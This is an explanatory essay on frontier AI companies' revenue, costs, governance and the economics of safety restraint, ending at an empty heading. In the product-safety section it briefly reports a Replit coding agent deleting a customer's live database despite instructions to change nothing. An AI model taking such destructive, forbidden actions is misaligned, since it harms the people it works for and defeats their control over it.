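# Safety, Regulation and Profit in the AI Industry

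## What AI companies earn and how their conduct can be governed

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). They sell systems that write software, do research and work for hours without supervision. Some of the people who build them think these systems could also do enormous damage. Whether the companies will restrain themselves or governments will have to restrain them depends partly on how much money a company gains by releasing a model early and how much it loses when something goes wrong.

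### How the money comes in

Customers pay for AI models in three main ways. Subscribers pay a flat monthly fee. Claude's basic paid plan costs $20, and plans for heavier use cost $100 or $200, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment-research firm Sacra. Software developers who build Claude into other products pay by the token, a fragment of text about the size of a short word. Anthropic's mid-priced model costs $2 per million tokens of input and $10 per million tokens of output, and Fable 5.1 costs five times as much. Business contracts combine a monthly fee for each employee with charges for usage.

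Anthropic earns most of its revenue from usage charges, which came to $26.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, compared with $6.9 billion from subscriptions. The reason is the spread of agents, which are models that carry out a job in many steps. An agent that fixes a bug reads the code, edits it, runs the tests and tries again. Every step uses tokens, so a customer's bill can multiply even if it adds no users. About 11,900 customers spent at least $100,000 each over the past year and supplied 74% of revenue, while some 40 million smaller ones supplied the rest. Sacra notes that many large buyers keep accounts with both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work to whichever has the better model that month.

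OpenAI relies more on consumers. Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), an article from a Chinese business site, reports that ChatGPT has more than 100 million paying users and that advertising contributes about 6% of revenue. Google DeepMind is a special case because its parent company can build Gemini into its search engine and office software and run it on chips it designs itself.

### Where it goes

Anthropic's operating expenses in the first half of 2026 were about $17 billion, more than half of which went to computing. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, reports $8.95 billion for computing and infrastructure, $3.15 billion for staff and $3.17 billion for sales, marketing and partnerships. The computing bill covers both training new models and answering customers' requests.

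AI developers also have to order computing capacity ("compute") long before they know what they will sell. Anthropic normally books it 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Deutscher (2026) in *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*. When demand exceeded its bookings in the third quarter, the company spent $5 billion on short-notice capacity at much higher prices.

Anthropic has committed to $895.4 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026), $69.8 billion falls due within twelve months, about half of the total by the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. Anthropic could avoid some of this spending, because about $213.8 billion is in deals that it can end or that depend on conditions not yet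 met. But some contracts are "take-or-pay", so Anthropic must pay whether or not it uses the machines.

Most customers have made no such promise in return. If a release slips by three months, for safety or any other reason, usage may stall or move to a rival while the developer still owes rent. This mismatch gives the developer a strong reason to keep releasing models, even if nobody at the company is greedy or careless.

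### Revenue, profit, cash flow and market value

People often mean different quantities when they argue about whether a law or a scandal "costs" an AI company. Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public, shows how much these quantities can differ.

Revenue is what a company earns from customers for services it has delivered. Anthropic's revenue was $16.956 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.555 billion in the second quarter and $1.382 billion a year earlier, as Rijo reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026).

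Whether Anthropic made a profit depends on which costs are counted. After all the costs of running the business, it had an operating loss of $567 million. Excluding pay in shares and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations, it had an "adjusted" operating profit of $2.463 billion, or 15% of revenue. Including everything, it had a net loss of $23.3 billion.

That last figure, a large loss, is mostly an accounting effect of Anthropic's rising value. The company had borrowed money through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can swap for shares. As investors valued the company more highly, the shares it might owe its lenders became worth more too, and accounting rules treat that increase as an expense. The increase made up most of a $21.9 billion charge.

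Anthropic's operating cash flow, the cash its operations brought in minus the cash they paid out, was $3.93 billion in the first half of 2026, although the company reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the same period. The total reached $6.6 billion by the end of September, growing even in the third quarter, when the company had an operating loss. However, Anthropic attributed the first-half improvement partly to the timing of payments from customers and to suppliers, and operating cash flow excludes spending on buildings and equipment.

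Market value is the share price multiplied by the number of shares, and it depends on the profits investors expect many years from now. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. On December 4 its shares were 45% above the offer price, which implies a market value of about $2.2 trillion for a company with $33 billion of revenue in nine months.

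Some figures still in circulation for Anthropic differ slightly from those in its amended filing, which added third-quarter accounts. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, came out five days before the amendment. It gives revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted margin of 11%, both from press reports, and compute commitments of roughly $800 billion. The amended filing replaces all three figures but matches Mowshowitz's figure of $3.9 billion for first-half cash flow.

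A fine is a one-time expense and may not lose a company any customers. A rule that adds three months of testing delays revenue while the company keeps paying for compute. A scandal can leave this quarter's revenue unchanged and still cut a company's market value by a tenth in an afternoon, because investors expect less from the next ten years. Share prices can also fall on news about another company's sales. On December 4, shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computers for AI, fell 12% after a report that OpenAI's growth had stalled.

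### OpenAI's finances

OpenAI has not yet sold shares to the public, so its figures come from leaks and are less trustworthy. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, relays reports of about $50 billion in annualized revenue at the end of November, flat for two months and some 20% below the company's expectations. Annualized revenue is an estimate of a full year's sales based on a shorter recent period. OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates the figure. Its actual third-quarter revenue was probably around $10 billion, since Huxiu puts Anthropic's at 1.7 times OpenAI's.

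OpenAI's losses are much larger than Anthropic's. Landymore gives an operating loss of $13.5 billion for the latest quarter, which would mean OpenAI lost more than a dollar for every dollar of sales. The company reportedly expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, and a person familiar with its finances told Forlini that it has $130 billion on its balance sheet. At this year's pace, that would last almost three years. For 2025, Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites leaked audited accounts that show OpenAI with revenue of $13.07 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026) also reports computing commitments of $750 billion through 2030, but Radar Digital is a minor outlet and the number needs better support.

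OpenAI depends on money from investors, and in early December it was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round after first aiming for $30 billion. News that frightens investors could therefore hurt it sooner than news that annoys users. Anthropic has more room to wait out a bad year because its operations bring in cash and it has $146.6 billion in cash, investments and available credit.

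### Forms of governance

Self-regulation means rules that a company or industry sets and enforces for itself without being legally required to. Its loosest form is the safety framework, a company's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. In November, Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently meet" one of the policy's thresholds, for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. But Anthropic wrote that threshold, judges whether it has been met, and can change it.

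A company can also write restraints into its own governing rules. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which Delaware law requires to balance shareholders' returns against the interests of the people it affects and a stated public purpose. A trust whose members have no financial stake generally has the power to elect a majority of the board. It is unclear how much these arrangements would restrain a determined management. Mowshowitz thinks the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

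A joint industry body is one step up. An example is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 to share safety practices. Members can compare practices and embarrass a company that lags behind, but they can do little else. A government-backed body has public money and official standing, even where companies take part by choice. One example is the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models with their developers' cooperation.

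California's SB 53, a disclosure law, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it lets the companies decide most of what the frameworks contain. The strictest form of regulation is a law that can block a release. The European Union's AI Act comes close, since it allows the European Commission to restrict a general-purpose model or withdraw it from the market.

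Moving up this ladder changes who writes the rule, who checks compliance, and what happens to a company that breaks it. Outside testers can take part at any level, but their independence is disputed. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, describes distrust of evaluators who have close ties to the industry and draw on the same pool of funders. Liability, the prospect of being sued or prosecuted after harm occurs, works alongside all of these forms. It doesn't require a regulator to approve anything in advance, but there must be a victim, a culprit and a court that can establish the link between them.

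### Who gets hurt, and who pays for caution

Product safety means protecting a system's own users and buyers from errors and misconduct that they would notice. In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted the live database of a customer, the investor Jason Lemkin, despite instructions to change nothing. Lemkin complained in public, and within days Replit's chief executive apologised and announced new safeguards. Because Lemkin was a paying customer with a large audience, the company had a strong commercial reason to fix the fault.

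Third-party harm falls on people who neither sell nor buy the system, and it can be catastrophic. Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that hackers it judged to be working for the Chinese state had used its coding agent against roughly thirty organisations and had broken into a few. The product worked for the hackers, and the organisations they attacked could not penalise Anthropic by cancelling a subscription, because they had none.

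Preventing that kind of harm can mean turning away paying customers and losing their revenue. According to Sacra, Anthropic estimates that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms supplied 5–7% of its revenue, or roughly $2 billion, in the first nine months of 2026. Only part of that amount is tied to dangerous misuse, because the estimate also includes ordinary breaches of contract.

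Anthropic has proposed "pacing the frontier", a deliberate slowing of AI progress. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the company will admit outside evaluators unilaterally but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. If Anthropic slowed down alone, its rivals could free-ride on its restraint. They would benefit from any reduction in risk while they kept working and won the customers who wanted the newest model. That is a sound reason to want a joint agreement, but a company that would rather not slow down at all could give the same reason, and outsiders have trouble telling the difference.

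### The four positions

The dispute is mainly about reckless deployment, which means releasing or using an AI system without the testing and safeguards its known risks require. People hold four main positions on what profit-seeking companies should or will do about it.

1. Reckless deployment causes harm, harm brings strict and costly laws, and companies should therefore restrain themselves to protect their own profits.
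2. Safer products earn more whatever lawmakers do, because customers, investors and insurers prefer a developer they can trust.
3. Competition punishes any company that is careful alone, so restraint will not last unless something binds all the rivals at once.
4. Regulation is a greater threat than the carelessness it targets, because it slows useful technology, favours the largest companies and hands the lead to countries with fewer rules.

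## The argument that reckless deployment brings costly regulation

According to the business case for self-restraint, a company that deploys a model recklessly raises the chance of a serious incident. Such an incident would turn the public and lawmakers against AI companies as a group, and lawmakers would pass strict rules that cut profits. If this prediction is right, a company that cares only about money should hold back now, because restraint costs less than the regulation that recklessness would bring.

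Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that frontier AI developers risk a rare, catastrophic and heavily publicized accident like the one in 1979 at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear power plant. In Trout's view, the public is already gloomy about AI, and such an accident would damage trust in every developer, including the careful ones. It could even cause a new "AI winter", a long period of reduced funding and interest in the field. Trout therefore urges governments that want the industry to grow to encourage joint safety efforts early, since public pressure after a disaster might force them to hold the industry back.

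An article in City Journal, the magazine of the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, makes a version of this argument that doesn't depend on an accident. It says that the anger is already visible in local fights against data centres and that the momentum towards new regulation is "likely unstoppable", so AI companies should write workable rules together before Congress writes worse ones. It relies on the law professor Aram Gavoor, who argues that the threat of outside regulation shrinks when "industries adopt genuinely effective self-regulatory regimes". Its model is FINRA, a private body that polices American stockbrokers under a federal agency's oversight.

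Other people also fear a disaster but don't argue that it would lead to lower profits. Computer Weekly reported that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told a conference in Singapore that it would be a serious mistake to wait for a major AI disaster before acting. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, calls for a law, modeled on aviation safety, that would let the government block dangerous releases. He bases the proposal on public safety, but it complicates the claim that strict rules lower profits, since a company that asks for a strict rule presumably doesn't expect that rule to ruin it.

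### The expected cost of a release

The argument can be written as a formula:

expected cost of a release = added chance of an incident × chance that the incident brings strict rules × loss from those rules

The numbers in this example are invented. An industry consists of five companies of equal size. One of them can earn $2 billion by releasing a model early, but doing so adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a serious incident. An incident has a 40% chance of leading to strict rules that would cost the industry $300 billion, and this company would pay a fifth of that.

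- Expected loss to the industry: 0.05 × 0.40 × $300 billion = $6 billion
- Expected loss to the company: 0.05 × 0.40 × $60 billion = $1.2 billion

The argument has force because the release adds only a 2% chance of strict rules, yet the industry's expected loss is $6 billion, three times what the release earns. But the company itself gains $2 billion and expects to lose only $1.2 billion, so it goes ahead. Its four rivals expect to lose the other $4.8 billion between them and gain nothing from the release.

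Now suppose all five reason the same way, and each still earns its $2 billion. Together they add about 25 points to the chance of an incident, so each expects to lose about $6 billion. All five would be better off if none had released early. But each gains by releasing early whatever the others do, because its own release adds only $1.2 billion to its expected losses.

Real companies would also have to estimate how much an incident adds to the political risk. If strict rules have a 30% chance of arriving without an incident, and an incident raises that to 40%, it adds only 10 points. The company's expected loss from the incident then drops from $1.2 billion to $300 million. So the more certain an executive is that regulation is coming anyway, the less this argument should persuade them.

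Delay also weakens the argument, because deployment brings in revenue this quarter, while a law may not pass and take effect for years. A company that discounts future money at 10% a year would treat a $1.2 billion loss five years away as a loss of about $750 million today. Trout expects companies fighting for survival to discount such risks even more heavily, because rare and uncertain losses matter less to them than this year's competitors.

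Trout thinks governments are increasingly likely to see AI as too important to the economy or to national security to let its makers fail. A government that would rescue a developer after a disaster might also hesitate to pass rules that would cripple it. If so, the 40% and $300 billion figures are both too high.

The formula includes harm to third parties only to the extent that lawmakers react to it. A company that followed the formula strictly would work hard to prevent a spectacular accident with an obvious culprit, but it would have much less reason to prevent slow or scattered harm that nobody traces back to AI. It would also have some reason to keep quiet about near misses.

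### Why one company's accident hurts its rivals

The example assumes that careful companies suffer for a careless one's accident. This happens when an industry has a shared reputation, so that the public and lawmakers judge all of its members by what one of them did. The management scholars King, Lenox and Barnett called this a "reputation commons" in 2002, by analogy with a fishing ground that many boats use and any of them can ruin. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) explains that a commons exists only when one company's actions change how outsiders judge the others.

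Yue and Ingram's *Industry Self-Regulation as a Solution to the Reputation Commons Problem* gives three reasons why outsiders lump an industry's companies together. The companies use similar technology and methods, so a failure at one is some evidence about the rest. Outsiders often lack the knowledge to tell the companies apart, or find it too expensive to acquire. And people remember extreme events far better than ordinary ones, so a single catastrophe can dominate how they see a whole industry. After BP's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, an index of the energy industry's reputation fell by 25%.

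Stock prices show the same effect. Barnett and King cite 1985 research which found that when one drug company recalled a product, the shares of 50 rivals fell by 1% as a group. In the car industry, when Ford or Chrysler announced a recall, General Motors lost more than the company that had made the faulty cars.

Lawmakers can punish a whole industry without wanting to. The American government could not determine which companies had filled the country's toxic waste dumps, so it charged all chemical producers a fee to clean them up. Barnett and King add that a single policy is also easier to run than many separate ones. A statute normally covers every company of a given kind, so even a legislature that knows who caused an accident will usually write a law that binds the other companies too.

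A bad enough accident can also change how people interpret later ones. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, small lapses in airline security that nobody would previously have noticed became news and led to calls for tighter rules. Barnett and King argue that after a major crisis, anyone's next mistake generally hurts every company more. The loss in the formula may therefore include years of harsher treatment as well as the first law.

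Frontier developers look like strong candidates for a shared reputation because they build similar systems by similar methods, and outsiders can't easily inspect them. Trout distinguishes everyday reliability from the risk of catastrophe. Customers can learn fairly well from reviewers and public tests which chatbot makes more mistakes, so a developer can earn a separate reputation for reliability. Nobody can observe in the same way which developer is least likely to cause a catastrophe.

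A good record doesn't necessarily protect a company. Activists campaigned against Nike and Starbucks although conditions at their suppliers were no worse than at their rivals' suppliers, and in some cases better. Yue and Ingram report that activists may even prefer to target responsible companies, because these are more likely to give in. *Weak links and the management of reputational interdependencies*, a case study of European chlorine producers, suggests that an industry's reputation is increasingly a "weak link" good, which depends more on the worst contributor than on the average. If that holds for AI, four companies could spend heavily on safety and still face the same consequences as a careless fifth.

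### Just enough restraint to keep the law away

Even if the companies manage to act together, they still have to decide how much restraint to offer, and a profit-seeking industry will offer no more than it needs to. The economists Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett worked out this minimum in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (1998), a working paper that became a journal article in 2000.

In their model of pollution, companies first choose how much to clean up voluntarily. Citizens see the result and decide whether to campaign for a law. If they campaign, both sides lobby, and the outcome determines how much more the companies have to clean up. Then the companies produce and sell their goods.

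Campaigning is expensive. Citizens have to find out what the pollution does to them, find one another, agree on a demand and pay for the lobbying. They stay at home as long as

U(V) ≥ U(T) − m − f

Here V is the voluntary clean-up, and T is the total clean-up that citizens would get after a campaign. U is the value to each citizen of a given amount of clean-up, after allowing for higher prices. Each citizen's spending on lobbying is m, and each citizen's share of the cost of organising is f. The companies choose the smallest V that satisfies this condition, provided it costs them less than fighting the campaign would.

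Suppose, with invented numbers, that a campaign against companies that had done nothing would win each citizen a law worth $100 at a cost of $30, leaving them $70 ahead. The companies must offer a little more than $70, because voluntary clean-up in the model is irreversible, and citizens who campaigned anyway would add to it and end up with clean-up worth more than $100. Say that $80 is enough. The citizens get $80 instead of $70, and the companies avoid both the stricter law and the cost of lobbying against it. Maxwell and colleagues proved that both sides gain in this way whenever companies head off a law, as long as neither side's lobbying does much to change how well the other's works.

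But $80 is less than $100, and the companies keep the difference because organising is hard. The harder it is, the less the companies have to offer, and if it is hard enough, they can offer nothing and still face no campaign. In this model, the law is also weaker than would be best for society, because there are many citizens and each is tempted to leave the lobbying to somebody else.

When citizens can organise easily, companies may respond in one of two ways. They may clean up more than a law would have required, to avoid having to lobby. Or, if organising is so easy that a law will come regardless, they may stop restraining themselves and spend their money on lobbying. A cynical company that shared City Journal's belief that regulation is nearly unstoppable could therefore do the opposite of what the article advises.

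The model does not include accidents, but it helps explain why they matter. Future victims of an AI-assisted attack don't know they will be victims, so they find it very hard to organise beforehand. A disaster identifies them, informs everybody else and gives them a common demand. This makes campaigning easier almost overnight, and the companies' restraint that previously kept lawmakers from intervening may no longer be enough.

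Maxwell and colleagues tested the theory on American factories, which from 1987 had to report their releases of hundreds of toxic chemicals. Releases of seventeen chemicals that they described as unregulated at the time fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992. To see whether fear of new laws was the reason, they compared states, using membership of two environmental groups to measure how easily residents could press for a law. Pollution might itself affect who joins such groups or where members live, so they used membership predicted from facts such as education and voting rather than actual membership. One extra member per thousand residents was associated with releases per dollar of goods shipped that were lower by about 5% of the average.

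Maxwell and colleagues also pointed to a federal programme that in 1991 asked companies to cut the same seventeen chemicals, with no penalty for refusing. Releases of these chemicals fell by 42% over the next three years, compared with 22% for the others that factories had to report. They read the programme as a hint that regulation might follow.

The evidence fits the theory, but it also fits other explanations. A state with many environmentalists probably has more customers, workers and neighbours who complain to factories directly. Investors also seem to have mattered. Share prices fell when the government first published the figures, and the companies whose shares fell most later cut their emissions more than their industry peers did. Nobody had collected comparable figures before 1987, so the study couldn't show how much of the decline would have happened anyway.

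The model assumes that the clean-up is binding, like a new production process that a factory can't cheaply remove, and this assumption fits AI badly. Maxwell and colleagues note that restraint has no strategic effect if companies can reverse it at will. An AI company that wants to hold off a law therefore needs a commitment device, an arrangement that makes its promise hard to break. A safety framework that the company can rewrite next year is a weak commitment device. Citizens also have to see the restraint before it can satisfy them, and they can check how much a factory pollutes far more easily than how carefully a developer tested a model.

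### The free-rider objection and the replies to it

The main objection is that each company has good reason to let the others be careful, even if the threat of regulation gives the industry as a whole good reason for care. The careless company, for example, leaves its rivals to lose $4.8 billion. Maxwell and colleagues found the same problem in their model. When companies clean up as much as they would jointly choose to, any one of them does better by doing nothing. Even if citizens then campaign, the idle company benefits from the milder law that results from its rivals' efforts.

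They also found that some restraint survives without any agreement. Each company contributes when the amount needed is small and it knows that its own failure to contribute would set off the campaign. This is hard to apply to AI because the companies would have to know where the tipping point lies. A developer that skips some tests adds a few points of risk and will probably get away with it, so it can easily persuade itself that its choice didn't matter.

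Larger companies might be more careful because they would bear more of the industry's loss. In the worked example, a company that expected to bear more than a third of the $6 billion loss would cancel the release, because its share would exceed the $2 billion it stands to gain. Companies should then be more careful in a market with two or three giants than in one with ten mid-sized rivals. But Maxwell and colleagues cite evidence that companies were more likely to make voluntary cuts in industries not dominated by a few big firms.

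A more promising reply is that the company that causes an incident usually bears more than its share of the cost, because victims sue it and customers leave. The company in the example comes out $800 million ahead, and the release adds 5 points to the chance of an incident. If an incident would cost the company more than $16 billion on top of its share of the cost of the rules, the release would lose money. That sum is large but not absurd for firms of this size. The reply is strongest when the harm is easy to trace and weak if outsiders blame the whole industry equally. The General Motors result suggests that a bystander can sometimes lose even more than the culprit.

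Companies can also form associations that punish members who cheat. Yue and Ingram studied the New York Clearing House Association, through which the city's banks settled payments with one another. During banking panics, the failure of one reckless bank could frighten depositors away from sound ones. The association inspected its members, punished them and could expel them, and Yue and Ingram conclude that it limited the damage that spread between banks. It helped that the bankers formed a close-knit community and had worked together before, and that the association could measure what each bank put in and took out.

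AI developers lack most of these. They trust one another less, and expulsion from the Frontier Model Forum, their joint safety body, would do a member little harm. Clothing companies in California had a similar problem after a sweatshop scandal in 1995. Some tried to form an alliance against sweatshops, but their competitors refused to join because they suspected a trick to gain an advantage.

Competition law is another obstacle, since regulators are suspicious when rivals meet to agree on how to behave. Maxwell and colleagues favour letting companies coordinate on restraint, because companies restrain themselves more when they coordinate. But Yue and Ingram note that established firms can use a joint scheme to shut out newer ones.

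### Compulsory insurance

Trout proposes making the companies insure one another. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI and might gain from more demand for it, but Trout reports that the company did not fund the research.

Insurance can easily make companies more careless, because a company that has passed its losses to an insurer has less reason to avoid them. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers can counter it by inspecting the companies they cover, charging riskier ones more, refusing to cover dangerous practices and paying for safety research. Insurance reduces harm only if these efforts outweigh the moral hazard. Trout expects the largest benefit for catastrophes that harm people who aren't the AI companies' customers, because ordinary market pressure does little to prevent those. Trout sees a weaker case for government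 action on everyday product faults, where companies can already buy some cover.

The proposal is for a narrow law that would require a few major developers to insure against the catastrophic risks that normal policies exclude. Ideally, they would do so through a single specialised mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. The law would bar a developer from using a pure captive, an insurer that it alone owns, because the risk would stay with the developer.

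In a mutual insurer, each developer helps to pay for the others' disasters, so it has a reason to inspect the other members. The insurer could set common safety standards, and government approval would protect the members from competition law. It could also fund research that each developer neglects because rivals would copy the results. American nuclear operators have a similar mutual, which requires its members to join the industry's own inspection body.

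Trout concludes that this could raise the developers' profits as well as public welfare, because it would help them avoid an AI Three Mile Island and the collapse in trust that would follow. In the worked example, the insurer could stop the early release by adding more than $800 million to the company's premium. But insurers base premiums on the claims they expect to pay. With a 5-point increase in risk, the insurer would charge that much only if it expected an incident to lead to at least $16 billion in claims. The premium would reflect the cost of a political backlash, which is central to the argument, only if the mutual's members chose to include it.

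The nuclear precedent is also mixed. The operators of Three Mile Island had liability insurance when the accident happened in 1979. Trout grants that sceptics have a point, but notes that nobody knows how many accidents there would have been without the insurer. That insurer had outside shareholders, and Trout takes the accident as a sign that mutuals are better at making companies police each other. This is weak evidence for such an important part of the design.

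Compulsory insurance might help with a danger that free-riding doesn't explain. A founder who doesn't care about profit may sincerely but wrongly believe that a new system is safe. The more developers there are who can act alone, the more likely it is that at least one will make this mistake, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. The prospect of lost profits won't deter such a founder, but an insurer that can inspect the system and refuse to cover it at least forces the founder to convince someone else that it is safe.

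Trout does not expect developers to set up this kind of insurer unless the law makes them. A company that accepts the reasoning therefore has grounds to lobby now for a law requiring one, which is different from restraining itself in the hope that no law will come.

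## The argument that safer products earn more

A company may have good commercial reasons to be careful even if no accident ever leads to a law. Buyers avoid products that hurt them, so a company can sell more of a safer product or charge more for it. If this pressure is strong enough, AI companies will be careful even without the fear of regulation.

### Why customers pay for safety

In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), Polinsky and Shavell illustrate the mechanism with the example of a chainsaw. If a $25 safety guard saves the user $100 in expected accident losses, a buyer who understands this will pay $25 more for the saw, so the manufacturer will fit the guard even if no law requires it.

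A company can lose much of its business when customers think its product is unsafe. The painkiller Tylenol had 35% of its market in 1982, when seven people died after taking contaminated capsules. Its share fell to 5%, then recovered to 24% after the maker introduced tamper-resistant packaging and gave away coupons. Volvo, by contrast, could charge extra for its cars because they did well in crash tests. But customers may be wrong about which products are safe. Audi's American sales fell by 69% after reports that its cars accelerated by themselves, although a government study later attributed the problem to driver error.

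The mechanism depends on buyers knowing the risk. Polinsky and Shavell expect it to be weaker when harm is small, rare, delayed, hidden or hard to trace to the product. They consider it most reliable for widely sold products, which journalists and regulators watch closely. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* makes the strongest version of the claim, that a well-functioning market delivers efficient safety without any liability law, but it assumes fully informed consumers. *Product safety, contracts, and liability*, a theoretical paper, describes conditions in which the seller disclaims responsibility in the contract and then spends too little on safety, even though buyers foresee the risk.

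AI developers have an advantage here because many of their customers are businesses that can test a model before committing to it. In an interview that McDowell (2026) introduced for Stanford's business school, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, said that most of the company's revenue comes from businesses, which don't want models that invent facts or produce harmful output. In her view, safety and revenue were completely aligned until recently.

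Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, made a similar case about agents in the company's late 2025 podcast episode *The Future of Intelligence*. He expects "cowboy operations" to lose business customers because companies that rent an agent will want to know the agent's limits. He made an exception for rogue states, rogue organisations and people who build on openly available models. Earlier that year he had sounded less confident about competition. Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025) reports his view that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep safe.

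A company that is careless about safety can also lose staff. Kahn (2025) reports in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* that Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI partly because they thought it put too much emphasis on commercial products. More colleagues soon followed. OpenAI lost some of the people who had built its early models, and Anthropic became one of its strongest competitors.

### The race to the top

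Anthropic's founders hoped that these pressures would change the whole industry. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls the idea a "race to the top". Anthropic would show that a company can build carefully and still succeed commercially, and AI companies would then compete on safety. If customers and staff prefer the careful company, its rivals have to copy its precautions or fall behind. Anthropic has made this argument for years, and TIME's profile of the company, *Inside Anthropic*, also reports it.

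If safer products earn more, competition gives companies a reason to take care, although it usually looks like a reason to cut corners. A safety-minded company also has a reason to sell powerful models rather than only warn about them, since rivals have little need to copy a company that has no customers. But Amodei, the person most closely associated with the argument, no longer thinks it is enough by itself. His essay warns that commercial incentives can also produce a race to the bottom, and it concludes that companies now need to slow the pace of progress as well as invest in preventing harm.

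In *Nirvana AI Governance*, the legal scholar Zhang (2025) has more faith in the market. Zhang accuses many would-be regulators of comparing real, flawed companies with an ideal government, when real governments often lack technical expertise and react slowly. The demand for a like-for-like comparison is fair. Zhang also argues that, with enough market pressure, AI companies will keep making their systems less risky voluntarily, but supports the argument with earlier legal scholarship rather than measurements of AI systems. Zhang says self-regulation works best when users can see the improvement, which is much the same condition that Polinsky and Shavell set.

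### How much safety the market supplies

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses a mathematical model to work out how much companies would spend on safety if they cared only about profit. In its example, one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot for their customers. The chatbot cuts the agencies' costs, but if it gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses reputation or pays a penalty. The provider loses nothing directly, but it has a reason to invest in safety because the agencies will pay more for a safer model.

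The companies act in this order:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to give the model.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over its fee.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add.
4. The firms compete by choosing how much to sell.

The cost of serving one customer is

c = a + b/n^β

Here a is the cost that would remain even with a perfectly trained model, and n is the amount of effective safety data. The size of the accident cost that training can remove depends on b, and how quickly training removes it depends on β. With b = 0.2 and β = 0.5, 100 units of data leave an accident cost of 0.2/√100 = 0.02 per customer on top of a. Quadrupling the data to 400 units halves this to 0.2/√400 = 0.01, and halving it again would take 1,600 units.

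A firm's own data counts in full because it fits the firm's business. The provider's data is more general, so Tsoy raises its quantity to a power ρ between 0 and 1 before adding it. If ρ is 0.5, then 10,000 units from the provider are worth 100 of the firm's own.

In an invented example, five agencies each handle 10 million bookings, and each unit of an agency's own data costs $100. Going from 100 to 400 units costs $30,000 and saves $100,000 in accidents. Going from 400 to 1,600 costs $120,000 and saves $50,000. The agency will therefore stop adding data somewhere between 100 and 1,600 units. If the agencies' services are moderately good substitutes for one another (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), Tsoy's formulas put the stopping point at about 510 units.

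### Competition among the buying firms

If the five agencies could agree on the level that maximised the industry's total profit, they would stop at only about 290 units. Competition makes them more careful than that, as the race to the top requires, because an agency with lower accident costs can take bookings from its rivals. The agency counts those bookings as a gain, although they only move from one company to another within the industry.

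But adding competitors doesn't always help. Each firm then has to spread the cost of training over fewer sales, so it may buy less training. Even when firms provide more safety than the industry would like, it can still be less than their customers would like. In the example, the best level for the agencies and their customers together is about 540 units, not counting any harm that accidents do to customers directly.

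### Why the provider may invest too little

The provider pays for safety training before it negotiates fees, so the firms do not have to reimburse it. The fees depend on what the model is worth to the firms, and the provider receives only part of that value.

Suppose the provider's data costs $4 a unit, ρ is 0.5, the agencies pay flat subscription fees on top of running costs, and the provider captures half of any gain. The provider will stop at about 980 units, although about 3,900 would be best for the industry. Going from 980 to 3,900 would save the agencies about $15,600 and cost the provider about $11,700, but the provider would capture only $7,800 of the savings. The agencies would gain by jointly paying for the extra training, but each bargains separately, so nobody arranges it.

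Underinvestment isn't inevitable. One round of the provider's training benefits every firm, so the return grows with the number of firms. With enough firms, the provider may invest so much that they invest nothing themselves. Tsoy finds that a provider invests more when it charges subscriptions than when it charges by the token, because token fees discourage firms from using the model. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from usage charges, which in Tsoy's analysis give the provider less incentive to invest.

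Extra training by the provider doesn't necessarily make the final product safer, either. In the example, the provider's 3,900 units are worth about 62 of an agency's own, so each agency buys 62 fewer and still ends up at 510. Until the provider supplies more than 260,000 units, its training saves the agencies money but doesn't prevent any more accidents.

Tsoy also considers a market with several providers. Competition lowers fees but doesn't change the amount of safety training, as long as switching is costly for customers. If customers could switch freely, providers would cut prices until they earned nothing from serving them. Sacra reported that many large buyers keep accounts with both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them, so switching may not be very costly in practice.

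### Minimum standards and liability

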